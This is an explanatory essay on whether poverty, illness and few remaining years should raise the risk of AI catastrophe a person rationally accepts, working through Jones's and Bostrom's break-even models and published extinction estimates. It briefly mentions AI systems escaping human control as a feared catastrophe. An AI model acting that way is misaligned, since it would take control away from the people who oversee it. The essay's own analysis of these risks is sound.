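# How present hardship shapes willingness to gamble on transformative AI

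## What is being gambled, and what counts as hardship

Someone with little to lose should accept worse odds for the same prize. If so, people who are poor, ill or insecure have reason to tolerate a higher chance of disaster from artificial intelligence than comfortable people do, because their present lives are worse and could improve more. The Stanford economist Charles Jones similarly suggests that the countries most willing to run the risk may not be wealthy ones like the United States, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of his work from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

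Put that way, the claim sounds close to a truism. Most of the difficulty is in the phrases "little to lose" and "the same prize", which need clarifying before any evidence can bear on them.

### The prize and the odds

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and daily life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is its extreme form.

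The hoped-for prize is wealth and health. Using one of the most optimistic growth forecasts, 10 percent a year, Jones calculates that world incomes would be more than fifty times higher after 40 years. By comparison, American income per person doubled over the last 40 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects even larger gains in health. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes cures for all diseases and therapies that give the old and sick their youth back. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports more restrained forecasts for rapid progress, with over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can now eradicate and a ten-year increase in life expectancy. Ten extra years and lasting youth are very different prizes, so people disagree about the size of the prize even before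 they consider the odds.

The gamble risks catastrophe, meaning an outcome of AI development that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People who worry about it mostly fear weapons built with AI's help or AI systems that escape human control. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes both a "dramatically better future" and a real risk of AI outrunning people's ability to understand or control it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

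The question of how large the risk is reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then supported him with an estimate of the risk (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). Scribner (2026) collected other people's estimates the same week in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman added two higher ones in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay that argues against the whole genre. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median estimates from a standing panel of experts, surveyed in May and June 2026.

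| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median panel expert, slow AI progress | 2% | AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median panel expert, rapid AI progress | 10% | The same | 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade | Axios |
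| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | No date | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | No date | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction, absent regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | Klainerman |
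| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | No date | Scribner |

These people are partly answering different questions. Scribner points out that "doom" means extinction to some and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others. Even careful writers can confuse these meanings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives Amodei's 25% as a chance of extinction, though his own words were vaguer. The panel estimated the odds of an event much milder than extinction, so the same experts' odds of extinction ought to be lower than the 2% and 10% in the table.

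No one has data to derive the numbers from, either. Hinton himself said that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026) makes roughly the same complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and thinks that a figure like Hubinger's lends scientific authority to a claim without data behind it. Klainerman calls the fears widely exaggerated. He accepts that many of the proofs AI produced in 2026 are correct, but sees no machine that invents new concepts or keeps improving itself without people.

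Such estimates can also move quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled a Harvard audience before and after a session of about an hour in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of why their first estimate was so high. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on that survey, the organisers defend the 5% by pointing out that four wordings drew similar answers, with one giving 10%. This makes it unlikely that the median is an accident of phrasing, but the researchers could still be wrong.

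### Expected utility and gamma

Economists usually compare gambles by their expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person who gets it. Economists calculate a gamble's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A coin toss between an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 2 has an expected utility of 6, so it is better than a guaranteed outcome worth 5 and worse than a guaranteed outcome worth 7.

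Utility differs from money because money loses value as a person gets more of it. An extra thousand dollars may mean a year of school fees to a poor family and pass almost unnoticed in a rich one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and a single number, gamma, often describes how steep the decline is. In the standard formula, the value of one more unit of consumption is proportional to

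1 ÷ (consumption)^gamma

With gamma at 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody. With gamma at 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, a person who consumes fifty times as much as her neighbour gets one fiftieth as much benefit from an extra dollar. With gamma at 2, she gets 1/2,500 as much.

Gamma also determines how a person feels about gambles over her own consumption, and this dual role causes a good deal of confusion. A person offered a coin toss that will either double or halve her consumption is indifferent if her gamma is 1 and refuses if it is 2. Her income makes no difference, because the formula treats proportional gambles alike at every level of wealth. So a poor person and a rich person can have the same attitude to risk and still have different reasons to gamble on AI.

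Gamma describes the slope of the curve, but not how good it is to be alive in the first place. Evaluating a gamble with one's life also requires a zero point, with being dead usually counted as zero.

### Break-even risk

Suppose, then, that a gamble can end in two ways: a catastrophe that kills the person and is worth zero to her, or a success that gives her a better life. The gamble is worth taking if the value of the better life, multiplied by the chance of getting it, exceeds the value of the life she has now. The highest probability of catastrophe at which that still holds is her break-even risk:

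break-even risk = 1 − (value of present life ÷ value of life if the gamble succeeds)

If her present life is worth 4 and success would make it worth 10, her break-even risk is 60%. At that risk, she has a 40% chance of a life worth 10, which has an expected value of 4, the same as her present life.

Suppose a better-off person's present life is worth 8. If success brings everyone to 10, her break-even risk is only 20%, and the opening claim looks right. But success might instead add 6 to each life, as happens under logarithmic utility when AI multiplies everyone's consumption by the same factor. She would then go from 8 to 14, with a break-even risk of 43%. If success made every life two and a half times as valuable, she would go from 8 to 20, both women would break even at 60%, and hardship would make no difference. The effect of hardship therefore depends on whether "the same prize" means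 the same final level, the same gain or the same proportional increase.

Hardship changes the decision only when the risk falls between the two women's break-even points. If those points are 43% and 60%, both women should accept the gamble at Hinton's estimate of 10–20% and refuse it at Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Their decisions should differ only around Irving's 50%.

The size of the prize matters as much as the odds. Bostrom applies the same rule to years of life, comparing 40 remaining years with 1,400, and gets a break-even risk of 97%. If the gain is instead the forecasters' ten additional years, the comparison is 40 with 50, and the break-even risk drops to 20%.

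All this arithmetic deliberately leaves out outcomes worse than death, the option of waiting until the technology is safer, and effects on anyone other than the person choosing.

### Forms of hardship

Hardship here means a poor present condition, whether from low income, illness, few remaining years, insecurity or recent loss. These conditions affect different parts of the decision to gamble, and there is no reason to expect them all to change people's willingness in the same direction.

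Low income raises the value of extra consumption, but it doesn't necessarily make a person's present life worth little to her. A poor person may well have little to lose in a bet with money, but in a catastrophe she stakes her life and her children's lives, which she may value as highly as anyone does. The 4 in the example is supposed to be her own valuation of her present life, relative to what success would bring her. An outsider who infers it from her income is assuming, without evidence, that being poor makes her value her life less.

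Illness and old age have a more direct effect, because people who are ill or old have fewer years to lose. They can also reduce the potential gain, since a patient who dies before the new treatments arrive, or before they reach her hospital, gets nothing even if the gamble succeeds.

A subsistence threshold, the level of resources below which a person's survival or social standing collapses, can make the same gamble sensible for someone just below it and unwise for someone just above it. For example, a family might need ten sacks of grain to last until the next harvest. If they are sure of nine, their best hope is a coin toss between twelve sacks and none. If they are sure of eleven, the same toss would be reckless. The family is almost equally poor in both cases, and no single value of gamma produces both choices.

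Insecurity from war, crime or a government that may fall makes keeping one's present life a gamble too. The value of that life is then an average over several possible futures, some of them terrible, so it can be low even for a person who is comfortable today.

Recent loss may affect willingness to gamble in a way that expected utility theory doesn't capture. Suppose the value of a woman's life has just dropped from 8 to 6, while her neighbour's has always been 6. Under expected utility theory, they should make the same choice. But they may choose differently if the woman measures every outcome against what she used to have and gambles to get it back.

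Hardship is distinct from risk tolerance, optimism about AI and consent, though these discussions often mention them together. Many poor people are cautious, a rich investor may expect great benefits from AI, and a person can be desperate for a cure without having consented to any gamble.

### Four questions

Arguments about hardship and AI tend to run four questions together:

1. Do worse-off people have reason to accept a higher risk of catastrophe?
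2. Do they accept more risk in other parts of life?
3. Do they say that they would accept more risk from AI?
4. May anyone else act for them on that ground?

The answers can differ. A model's assumptions can imply that a poor person has reason to gamble, while actual poor people turn down gambles because one bad season would ruin them. People who take dangerous jobs for better pay may never have thought about AI. Someone who tells a pollster that she welcomes AI may be thinking about the AI on her phone, not about extinction risk.

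The question about acting for others is a moral one, and data on the other three questions would not settle it. A migrant who boards an unsafe boat risks mainly her own life, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had refused the gamble. The people who take the gamble are also seldom the ones in hardship. Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and may take gambles that the average person would not.

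### What a choice reveals about attitudes to risk

Risk attitude is how a person ranks gambles with known odds, apart from what she believes the odds to be. Whether she accepts a gamble can also depend on her beliefs about the odds, so acceptance alone doesn't show that she is bolder than someone who declines.

If success would bring each of the two women to 10 and both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, the one whose present life is worth 4 accepts the gamble and the one at 8 declines. Both choose the higher expected utility, so their attitudes are identical and only the stakes differ. People can also choose differently because their beliefs differ. If two people both break even at a 60% chance of catastrophe, one who believes Hubinger's figure of a little over 10% accepts and one who believes Williams's 70% refuses.

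The risk people will accept also depends on their alternatives. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is surely right for the plane, since the benefit is only a journey and a safer flight probably leaves the same day. But if the same passenger were dying and needed an operation to survive, she might accept a 10% risk from it without any change in her attitude to risk.

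To measure people's attitude toward risk, a researcher has to hold other factors constant, for instance by offering everyone the same lottery with stated chances and real money. This method is still imperfect across incomes, because a fifty-dollar prize matters more to a participant who earns that much in a week than to one who would spend it on lunch.

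## How income changes the risk worth taking

Income affects both what a person risks in a gamble on AI and what she could gain from it. Economists who study the question mostly start from a small model by Charles Jones, which appeared first in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), and then in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). Jones had the average American in mind and mentioned poorer people only in passing. Extending the model to them takes only arithmetic, but under one common assumption the result implies that billions of people would be better off dead.

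### Jones's model

Imagine a society that has a powerful AI and must decide how many years to run it. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Once the society switches the AI off, growth stops and consumption stays at its new level for good. Jones also lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, which removes any question of timing. After T years of use,

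consumption = starting consumption × e^(0.10 × T)

chance of survival = e^(−0.01 × T)

An extra year of AI is worth having as long as the growth it brings outweighs the risk to people's lives. Jones measures both in years of consumption. If a year of life is worth v years of consumption to the person living it, one more year of AI brings a loss of 1% of v years' consumption and a gain of 10% of one year's, so the society should continue until v reaches 10.

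For the average American today, Jones puts v at about 6. He gets this from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in return for $1,000. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. American regulators use roughly that figure, which Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) means society would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of one person dying. A 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life, or about 6 times average annual consumption of roughly $40,000. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept for certain death.

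The outcome depends on gamma. Under logarithmic utility, where gamma is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is 67%, so the model's best choice for someone with quite ordinary-looking preferences carries a one-in-three chance of killing everybody.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the society should stop when v reaches 5. It is already 6, so the society should never switch the AI on. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", and the answer changes from 40 years to zero depending on which one is used, so it is not a forecast.

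With gamma at 2 and the yearly risk back at 1%, v climbs much faster and reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With gamma at 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2%. The runs are this short because utility has a ceiling whenever gamma is above 1. On a scale where death is 0 and the average American's life is 6, the ceiling at gamma 2 is 7, so unlimited wealth would make that life only a sixth better.

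Jones then considers a single irreversible choice between adopting the AI, with a one-time risk of extinction, and carrying on with 2% growth. These are the break-even risks:

| Gamma | Growth of 10% | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When gamma is 2, moving from fast growth to infinite wealth barely changes the risk worth taking, while halving mortality multiplies it by six. The ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the value of extra years of life.

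These figures may be off in both directions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, repeats the point that new products may raise the ceiling, since no amount of money could buy modern medicine a thousand years ago. That would make the lower rows too cautious. The growth assumption, however, is generous. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back growth until nearly all of them are automated, while the dangers may come sooner.

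### The same gamble at different incomes

Jones expects people with very low consumption, whether in the poorest countries or in the United States, to be more willing to gamble their lives for much higher living standards. An extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person, which is the reason he gave SIEPR, but 10% growth also brings her far fewer dollars than it brings a rich person. Under logarithmic utility these two effects cancel exactly, so her greater willingness to gamble comes entirely from the lower value of her present life, measured in the same utility.

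Lower income can reverse the decision not to use the AI. In the case with a 2% yearly risk, Americans should never switch it on. But in a country with a tenth of American consumption, v is 3.7 under logarithmic utility, below the stopping point of 5, so that country should run the AI for 13 years and accept a total risk of 23%. Conversely, according to a summary of Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton series, life may be too valuable to justify any risk if consumption is high enough without AI.

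A one-off gamble is simpler to follow. Set American consumption at 1 and death at 0. Under logarithmic utility, the value of a life at consumption c is then

6 + ln(c)

Suppose that success raises consumption 50-fold. The average American's utility rises from 6 to 9.9, so her break-even risk is 1 − 6/9.9, or about 39%. A woman who lives on a fiftieth of American consumption, about $800 a year, starts with a utility of 2.1. Success raises her to today's American level of 6, so her break-even risk is 1 − 2.1/6, or 65%. She would gain far more if success instead brought everyone to the same final level of consumption, 50 times today's American average.

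| Present consumption | Value of present life | Break-even risk if own consumption rises 50-fold | Break-even risk if everyone reaches 50 times the US level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average | 6.0 | 39% | 39% |
| A tenth of it | 3.7 | 51% | 63% |
| A fiftieth of it | 2.1 | 65% | 79% |

The poorer woman needs only a fourfold gain in consumption, not a 50-fold one, to tolerate as much risk as the American. But if the benefits of AI go mostly to rich countries and her consumption only doubles, her break-even risk falls to 25%, and she should be more cautious than the American. The risk worth taking for poor people therefore depends as much on how much of the gain reaches them as on how poor they are.

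Her figure is also the least certain in the table. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025), a study of economic growth that Jones co-wrote, starts from an official value of a statistical life of $7.4 million in 2006 and gets a v of 4.87 instead of 6. This raises the American's break-even risk from 39% to 45% and the poorest woman's from 65% to 80%. Hers rises more because her present life is worth so little on this scale that a modest cut to the American v removes more than half of its value.

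### When the formula rates a life as worse than death

Many economists think gamma is higher than 1. With gamma at 2, and the average American's life still worth 6, the value of a life at consumption c becomes

7 − 1/c

For the average American, a 50-fold rise in consumption now justifies a risk of only 14%. The break-even risk is 28% for someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 71% for someone who consumes a fifth as much. So far, this seems to support a much stronger version of the claim that hardship makes people more willing to gamble.

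At a seventh of American consumption, however, 1/c equals 7 and the value of life is zero. Below that, it is negative. At a tenth of American consumption, it is −3 and the break-even formula gives 144%, which is impossible for a probability. Taken literally, the model implies that a person at that income should accept certain death for nothing in return.

The model's line is a seventh of $40,000, which is about $5,700 a year, or $15.65 a day. According to *Poverty's meteoric rise*, a data page from the anti-poverty campaign ONE, 3.7 billion people, 47% of humanity, live on less than $8.30 a day. In sub-Saharan Africa the share is 88%. The comparison is rough, since national consumption totals and household surveys count different things, but $8.30 is only about half of the model's line. Someone living on $8.30 a day scores −6.2, which would make her life about as bad as the average American's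 is good. The average American of 1870 scores −11 if consumption has risen in step with income per person, which has grown about 18-fold since then.

Adhami and colleagues had the same problem with their lower starting value. With gamma at 2, the value of life in 1960 was negative in 84 of their 101 countries.

The formula relies on the rate at which Americans trade money for small risks of death, and on an assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value. Together they fix the height and slope of the curve at the American average. The curve at lower incomes is extrapolated from there. Nothing in the calibration comes from a person who lives on $8 a day, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a discovery about poor people's lives.

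The extrapolation also conflicts with how poor people behave. People whose lives were worse than death would pay to increase their risk of dying and would regard a vaccine as a harm. Poor people buy medicine and go to great lengths to keep themselves and their children alive. Adhami and colleagues likewise note that the negative values are hard to reconcile with estimates from poorer countries, which show people giving up money for safety. The formula's implication that several billion people's lives are not worth living is therefore a reason to doubt the formula.

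The same doubt applies to incomes just above the line. The 71% at a fifth of American consumption is high only because the curve is already falling steeply toward zero, which it reaches at a seventh. With gamma at 3, the curve reaches zero at 28% of American consumption, so a person at a fifth would count as better off dead.

Logarithmic utility mostly avoids this problem because it reaches zero at about $100 a year, less than anyone can live on. But this works only if the American value of a statistical life is high enough. When Adhami and colleagues halved the value they used, logarithmic utility gave negative values in 67 of the 101 countries.

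### Three ways to repair the calibration

One repair is to choose a different zero point. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set utility to zero at subsistence, so that no one who can stay alive has a life worse than death. They then ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. With growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, the answer is 45% under logarithmic utility, 0.28% with gamma at 1.5, and about 0.001% with gamma at 2. (Their text prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table gives it as a probability of 0.0028.)

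These numbers are tiny more because of the zero point than because of gamma. The values in the table fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times the subsistence level. A planner who starts that far above subsistence is already close to maximum utility and has almost nothing to gain. At gamma 1.5, that starting level also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas the American evidence points to 6.

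Setting the subsistence level at a more realistic 1% of American consumption, or $400 a year, while keeping gamma at 2 helps, but not enough. Break-even risks for a 50-fold gain are then 1% at the American consumption level, 10% at a tenth of it and 49% at a fiftieth. Poorer people still tolerate more risk, and nobody's life is assigned a negative value. But a year of American life is now worth 99 years' consumption, more than what Americans pay for safety implies. With gamma fixed at 2, the subsistence level is the only free number left, and no value for it can both match what Americans pay for safety and fall below the consumption of the poorest people alive.

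Adhami and colleagues avoid this problem by letting gamma vary. They set it at 2 for the United States in 2006 and let it fall with consumption, to about 0.5 at a tenth of the American level and 0.2 at a fiftieth. The curve then fits the American figure and reaches zero only at the lowest consumption in their data, Zimbabwe's in 1995. It implies break-even risks of about 11%, 73% and 95% at the three incomes. The curve values a life in Zimbabwe in 1995 at zero only because it had to end somewhere, so I would not put weight on the 95% figure.

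The second repair is to lower gamma. With gamma at 2/3, no one's life has negative value at any income, but the pattern for a 50-fold gain reverses, and break-even risk now falls as consumption falls. It is 57% for the average American, 46% at a tenth of her consumption and 36% at a fiftieth. With gamma at 5/6, it is 48% for everyone. Lowering gamma to 1 or less also brings back a problem at very high consumption, because utility then has no ceiling and the promise of unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, which is one of his reasons for preferring values above 1.

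The third fix is to measure the value of life in each country rather than extend an American curve to the others. If a year of life is worth six years of local consumption everywhere, everyone has the same break-even risk for a 50-fold gain, which is 39% under logarithmic utility and 14% with gamma at 2. If it is worth only two years' consumption in a poor country, the break-even risks there rise to 66% and 33%. This approach relies least on theory because it doesn't require comparing a poor person's wellbeing with a rich person's, but it does require good local data.

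The table compares the versions. The first three columns of figures are for a 50-fold rise in one's own consumption, and the last two are for a world in which everyone reaches 50 times the American level.

| Version | US average | A tenth | A fiftieth | A tenth, same final level | A fiftieth, same final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, American curve | 39% | 51% | 65% | 63% | 79% |
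| Gamma 2, American curve | 14% | No meaning | No meaning | No meaning | No meaning |
| Gamma 2, zero at 1% of US consumption | 1% | 10% | 49% | 10% | 50% |
| Gamma rising with consumption | 11% | 73% | 95% | 73% | 95% |
| Gamma 5/6, American curve | 48% | 48% | 48% | 65% | 73% |
| Gamma 2/3, American curve | 57% | 46% | 36% | 69% | 73% |
| Logarithmic, life worth six years' local consumption | 39% | 39% | 39% | 51% | 57% |
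| Gamma 2, life worth six years' local consumption | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

If AI would bring everyone to the same final level of consumption, poorer people should accept at least as much risk as richer people in every version that gives an answer. This must be true if everyone has the same utility curve, because poorer people start worse off and end in the same place. Measuring the value of life locally could reverse the result, but only if poor people valued a year of life at more years of their own consumption than Americans do. With gamma at 2, slightly more than the American figure of six years would be enough. Under logarithmic utility, a person at a tenth of American consumption would have to value it at more than about nine and a half years. The average American also remains cautious across the versions when gamma is 2, with break-even risks between 1% and 14%. If AI instead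 multiplies everyone's consumption by the same factor, hardship can raise risk tolerance, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the version.

### How the value of a statistical life changes with income

For these proportional gains, whether the poor should accept more or less risk depends on whether v is lower or higher among them. Economists measure this with the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, a person with a tenth of the income pays a tenth as much for the same safety, and v is the same for both. Above 1, v is lower among the poor, so they should accept more risk for the same proportional gain, and below 1, v is higher, so they should accept less.

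In Jones's formula, the elasticity equals gamma + 1/v, and it rises as income falls. For the average American, it is about 1.2 under logarithmic utility and about 2.2 when gamma is 2, though few estimates are close to 2.2.

Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analysed surveys from many countries that asked people what they would pay for lower risks. They estimate that the value of a statistical life has an income elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. Taken literally, these estimates would make a year of life worth more years of consumption in a poor country than in a rich one, the opposite of what Jones's remark requires. Other evidence is mixed. Adhami and colleagues cite a review of more than 40 studies that typically found elasticities below 1, but also two studies of changes within countries that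 found elasticities above 1. They also cite estimates of the value of life in Kenya that are low enough to suggest an elasticity above 1.

The low elasticity estimates can't hold at very low incomes. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, observe that American agencies typically assume 0.4 to 0.6, and that such values look nonsensical for much poorer populations. With an elasticity of 0.5, the woman who lives on $800 a year would have a value of a statistical life of $1.4 million, and would pay $1,400 to escape a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, which is more than she lives on in a year. With an elasticity of 1, she would pay $200, still a quarter of her annual consumption.

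An elasticity near 1 is probably the best single guess for poor countries, and it implies that income makes little difference to the risk worth taking for a proportional gain. But the evidence for it is thin. Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, point out that researchers know much less about these values in lower-income populations than in rich countries. A low figure there is also hard to interpret, because what people pay for safety depends on how much cash they have as well as how much they want to live.

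## How illness, age and remaining years change the risk worth taking

In Jones's model, halving mortality can justify taking far more risk than unlimited consumption can. Nick Bostrom's case for accepting a risk of catastrophe also depends mostly on lower mortality, which should matter most to people who expect to die soon.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation, rather than to Russian roulette as people who fear it sometimes do. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but if she refuses surgery, she faces a small risk of death every day and will probably die within months. He thinks humanity is in a similar position, since disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day and almost everyone now alive will be dead within several decades.

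His paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because everyone now alive would die early, and the loss of future generations doesn't count.

In the simplest version of his model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Launching it increases the quality-adjusted years that people can expect to live if the risk of immediate extinction is below

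1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

Here q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after a successful launch, and m0 and m1 are the corresponding yearly risks of death. Someone who faces the same risk m every year can expect to live 1/m more years. The formula therefore gives the familiar break-even risk, with a life valued at its quality times its expected length.

Bostrom sets m0, an annual death rate, at 2.5%, which gives people an average of 40 more years. That is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. For m1, the rate after a success, he uses the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate permanently, people would live another 1,400 years on average. He also considers a much smaller success, in which they can expect 60 more years instead of 40.

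| Expected years after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Present quality of life and income greatly affect the risk worth taking if success offers 60 years of life, but hardly affect it if success offers 1,400. Under logarithmic utility, a 50-fold rise in consumption gave a break-even risk of 39% for the average American and 65% for a woman who consumes a fiftieth as much. If success also lengthens both lives from 40 to 60 years, the break-even risks rise to 60% and 77%. If it lengthens them to 1,400 years, the risks are 98.3% and 99.0%, and very few estimates of the risk from AI fall between those two figures.

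### People with few years left

Bostrom considers the average person, but his rule also applies to someone who is old or gravely ill. The table gives break-even risks for four people who differ only in how long they can expect to live without superintelligence. The last column applies a discount rate of 3%, which means a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year further in the future it falls.

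| Years left | Success adds 20 years | Success brings 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 95.7% | 34% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% | 44% |
| 10 | 67% | 99.3% | 76% |
| 2 | 91% | 99.9% | 94% |

Discounting makes a large difference because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a 3% annual discount rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18 years and one of 1,400 is worth only 33. This makes the potential gain much smaller, so how long a person has left again affects how much risk is worth taking.

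If success instead halved everyone's yearly risk of death, it would double everyone's remaining years. Without discounting, the break-even risk would be 50% for both the dying patient and the healthy 20-year-old.

A short remaining life is a reason to gamble only if the benefits come quickly, and all these figures assume that cures arrive on the day of the launch. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom notes that new medicines need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world, though he is discussing weaker AI systems that come before superintelligence. If a catastrophe would be immediate but the cures took ten years, a patient with two years left would have less than a 1% chance of living to see them. Assuming the cures add 20 years of life, her break-even risk falls from 91% to 6%, while for someone with 40 years left it falls only from 33% to 28%. With a five-year delay, her break-even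 risk is still the higher of the two, at 45% against 31%.

### When waiting is an option

The heart patient might also postpone her operation until surgeons have a safer method. Bostrom models this by assuming that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth a year, waiting a year lowers it by five percentage points. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, so the wait is worth it. Once the risk is down to 10%, waiting another year lowers it by only one point and is no longer worth it.

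The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

where r is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 for a cut of a tenth a year. For the average person this comes to 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is therefore about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, a little over nine years. Very fast progress makes for a short wait because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress often does too, because there is little to wait for.

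Applying the formula to people with different numbers of years left shows who loses most from a delay. The table is based on the assumptions that success brings 1,400 years of life, that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and that future years are not discounted.

| Years left | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
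| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 2 | 82% | None |

These four people would accept nearly the same risk if the only choice were to launch now or never, because the prize is enormous. Once they can wait, they disagree sharply about whether to launch now, although the prize is the same. Nearly everyone wants the launch eventually, but the patient with two years left would not survive a long delay.

Present quality of life matters less to the timing. With a 3% discount rate and 40 years left, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to 15% if life afterwards is no better than now, 25% if it is twice as good and 32% if it is ten times as good. Even an infinitely good life would not raise the figure above 34%, because a person who wants to reach that life also wants the launch to succeed. Without discounting, all three figures would be about 19%, so discounting makes a comfortable person wait longer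 and a miserable one launch sooner.

Bostrom also considers that extra years may lose value as a life gets longer. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once. He uses the kind of curve economists use for consumption, but with a curvature of only 0.26, from studies of how people value length of life. Someone with that curve would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% risk of death to double her remaining years. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, the curve lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year.

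In his more elaborate models, safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In one scenario, that point is five years away, and the best pause after it is nine months if the risk today is 20%, or 1.3 years if it is 50%. He sums up such results with the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These pauses are brief for the average person, but a very ill patient who expects to live two years has nearly an even chance of dying during a pause of 1.3 years.

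Better medicine that didn't depend on transformative AI would weaken the case for launching it soon. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Most people alive today could then still expect to live to see the launch, and it would be much less risky.

### Old, sick and poor people

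Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching even sooner. For old and sick people, the conclusion follows from the timing formula if the cures reach them in time. For poor people, it depends on how much better their lives would become and on whether they have fewer years left.

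The second condition is less obvious than it sounds, because poor countries have young populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Bostrom says that the gap narrows considerably, but does not close or reverse, if one averages the remaining years of everyone alive. He gives no figures, and the claim is doubtful as a general rule. For example, a poor country might have a life expectancy of 60 and a median age of 18, and a rich one might have 84 and 48. These numbers are illustrative but realistic for parts of West Africa and for Japan. Subtracting median age from life expectancy, a shortcut Bostrom uses for the whole world, gives 42 remaining years in the poor country and 36 in the rich one.

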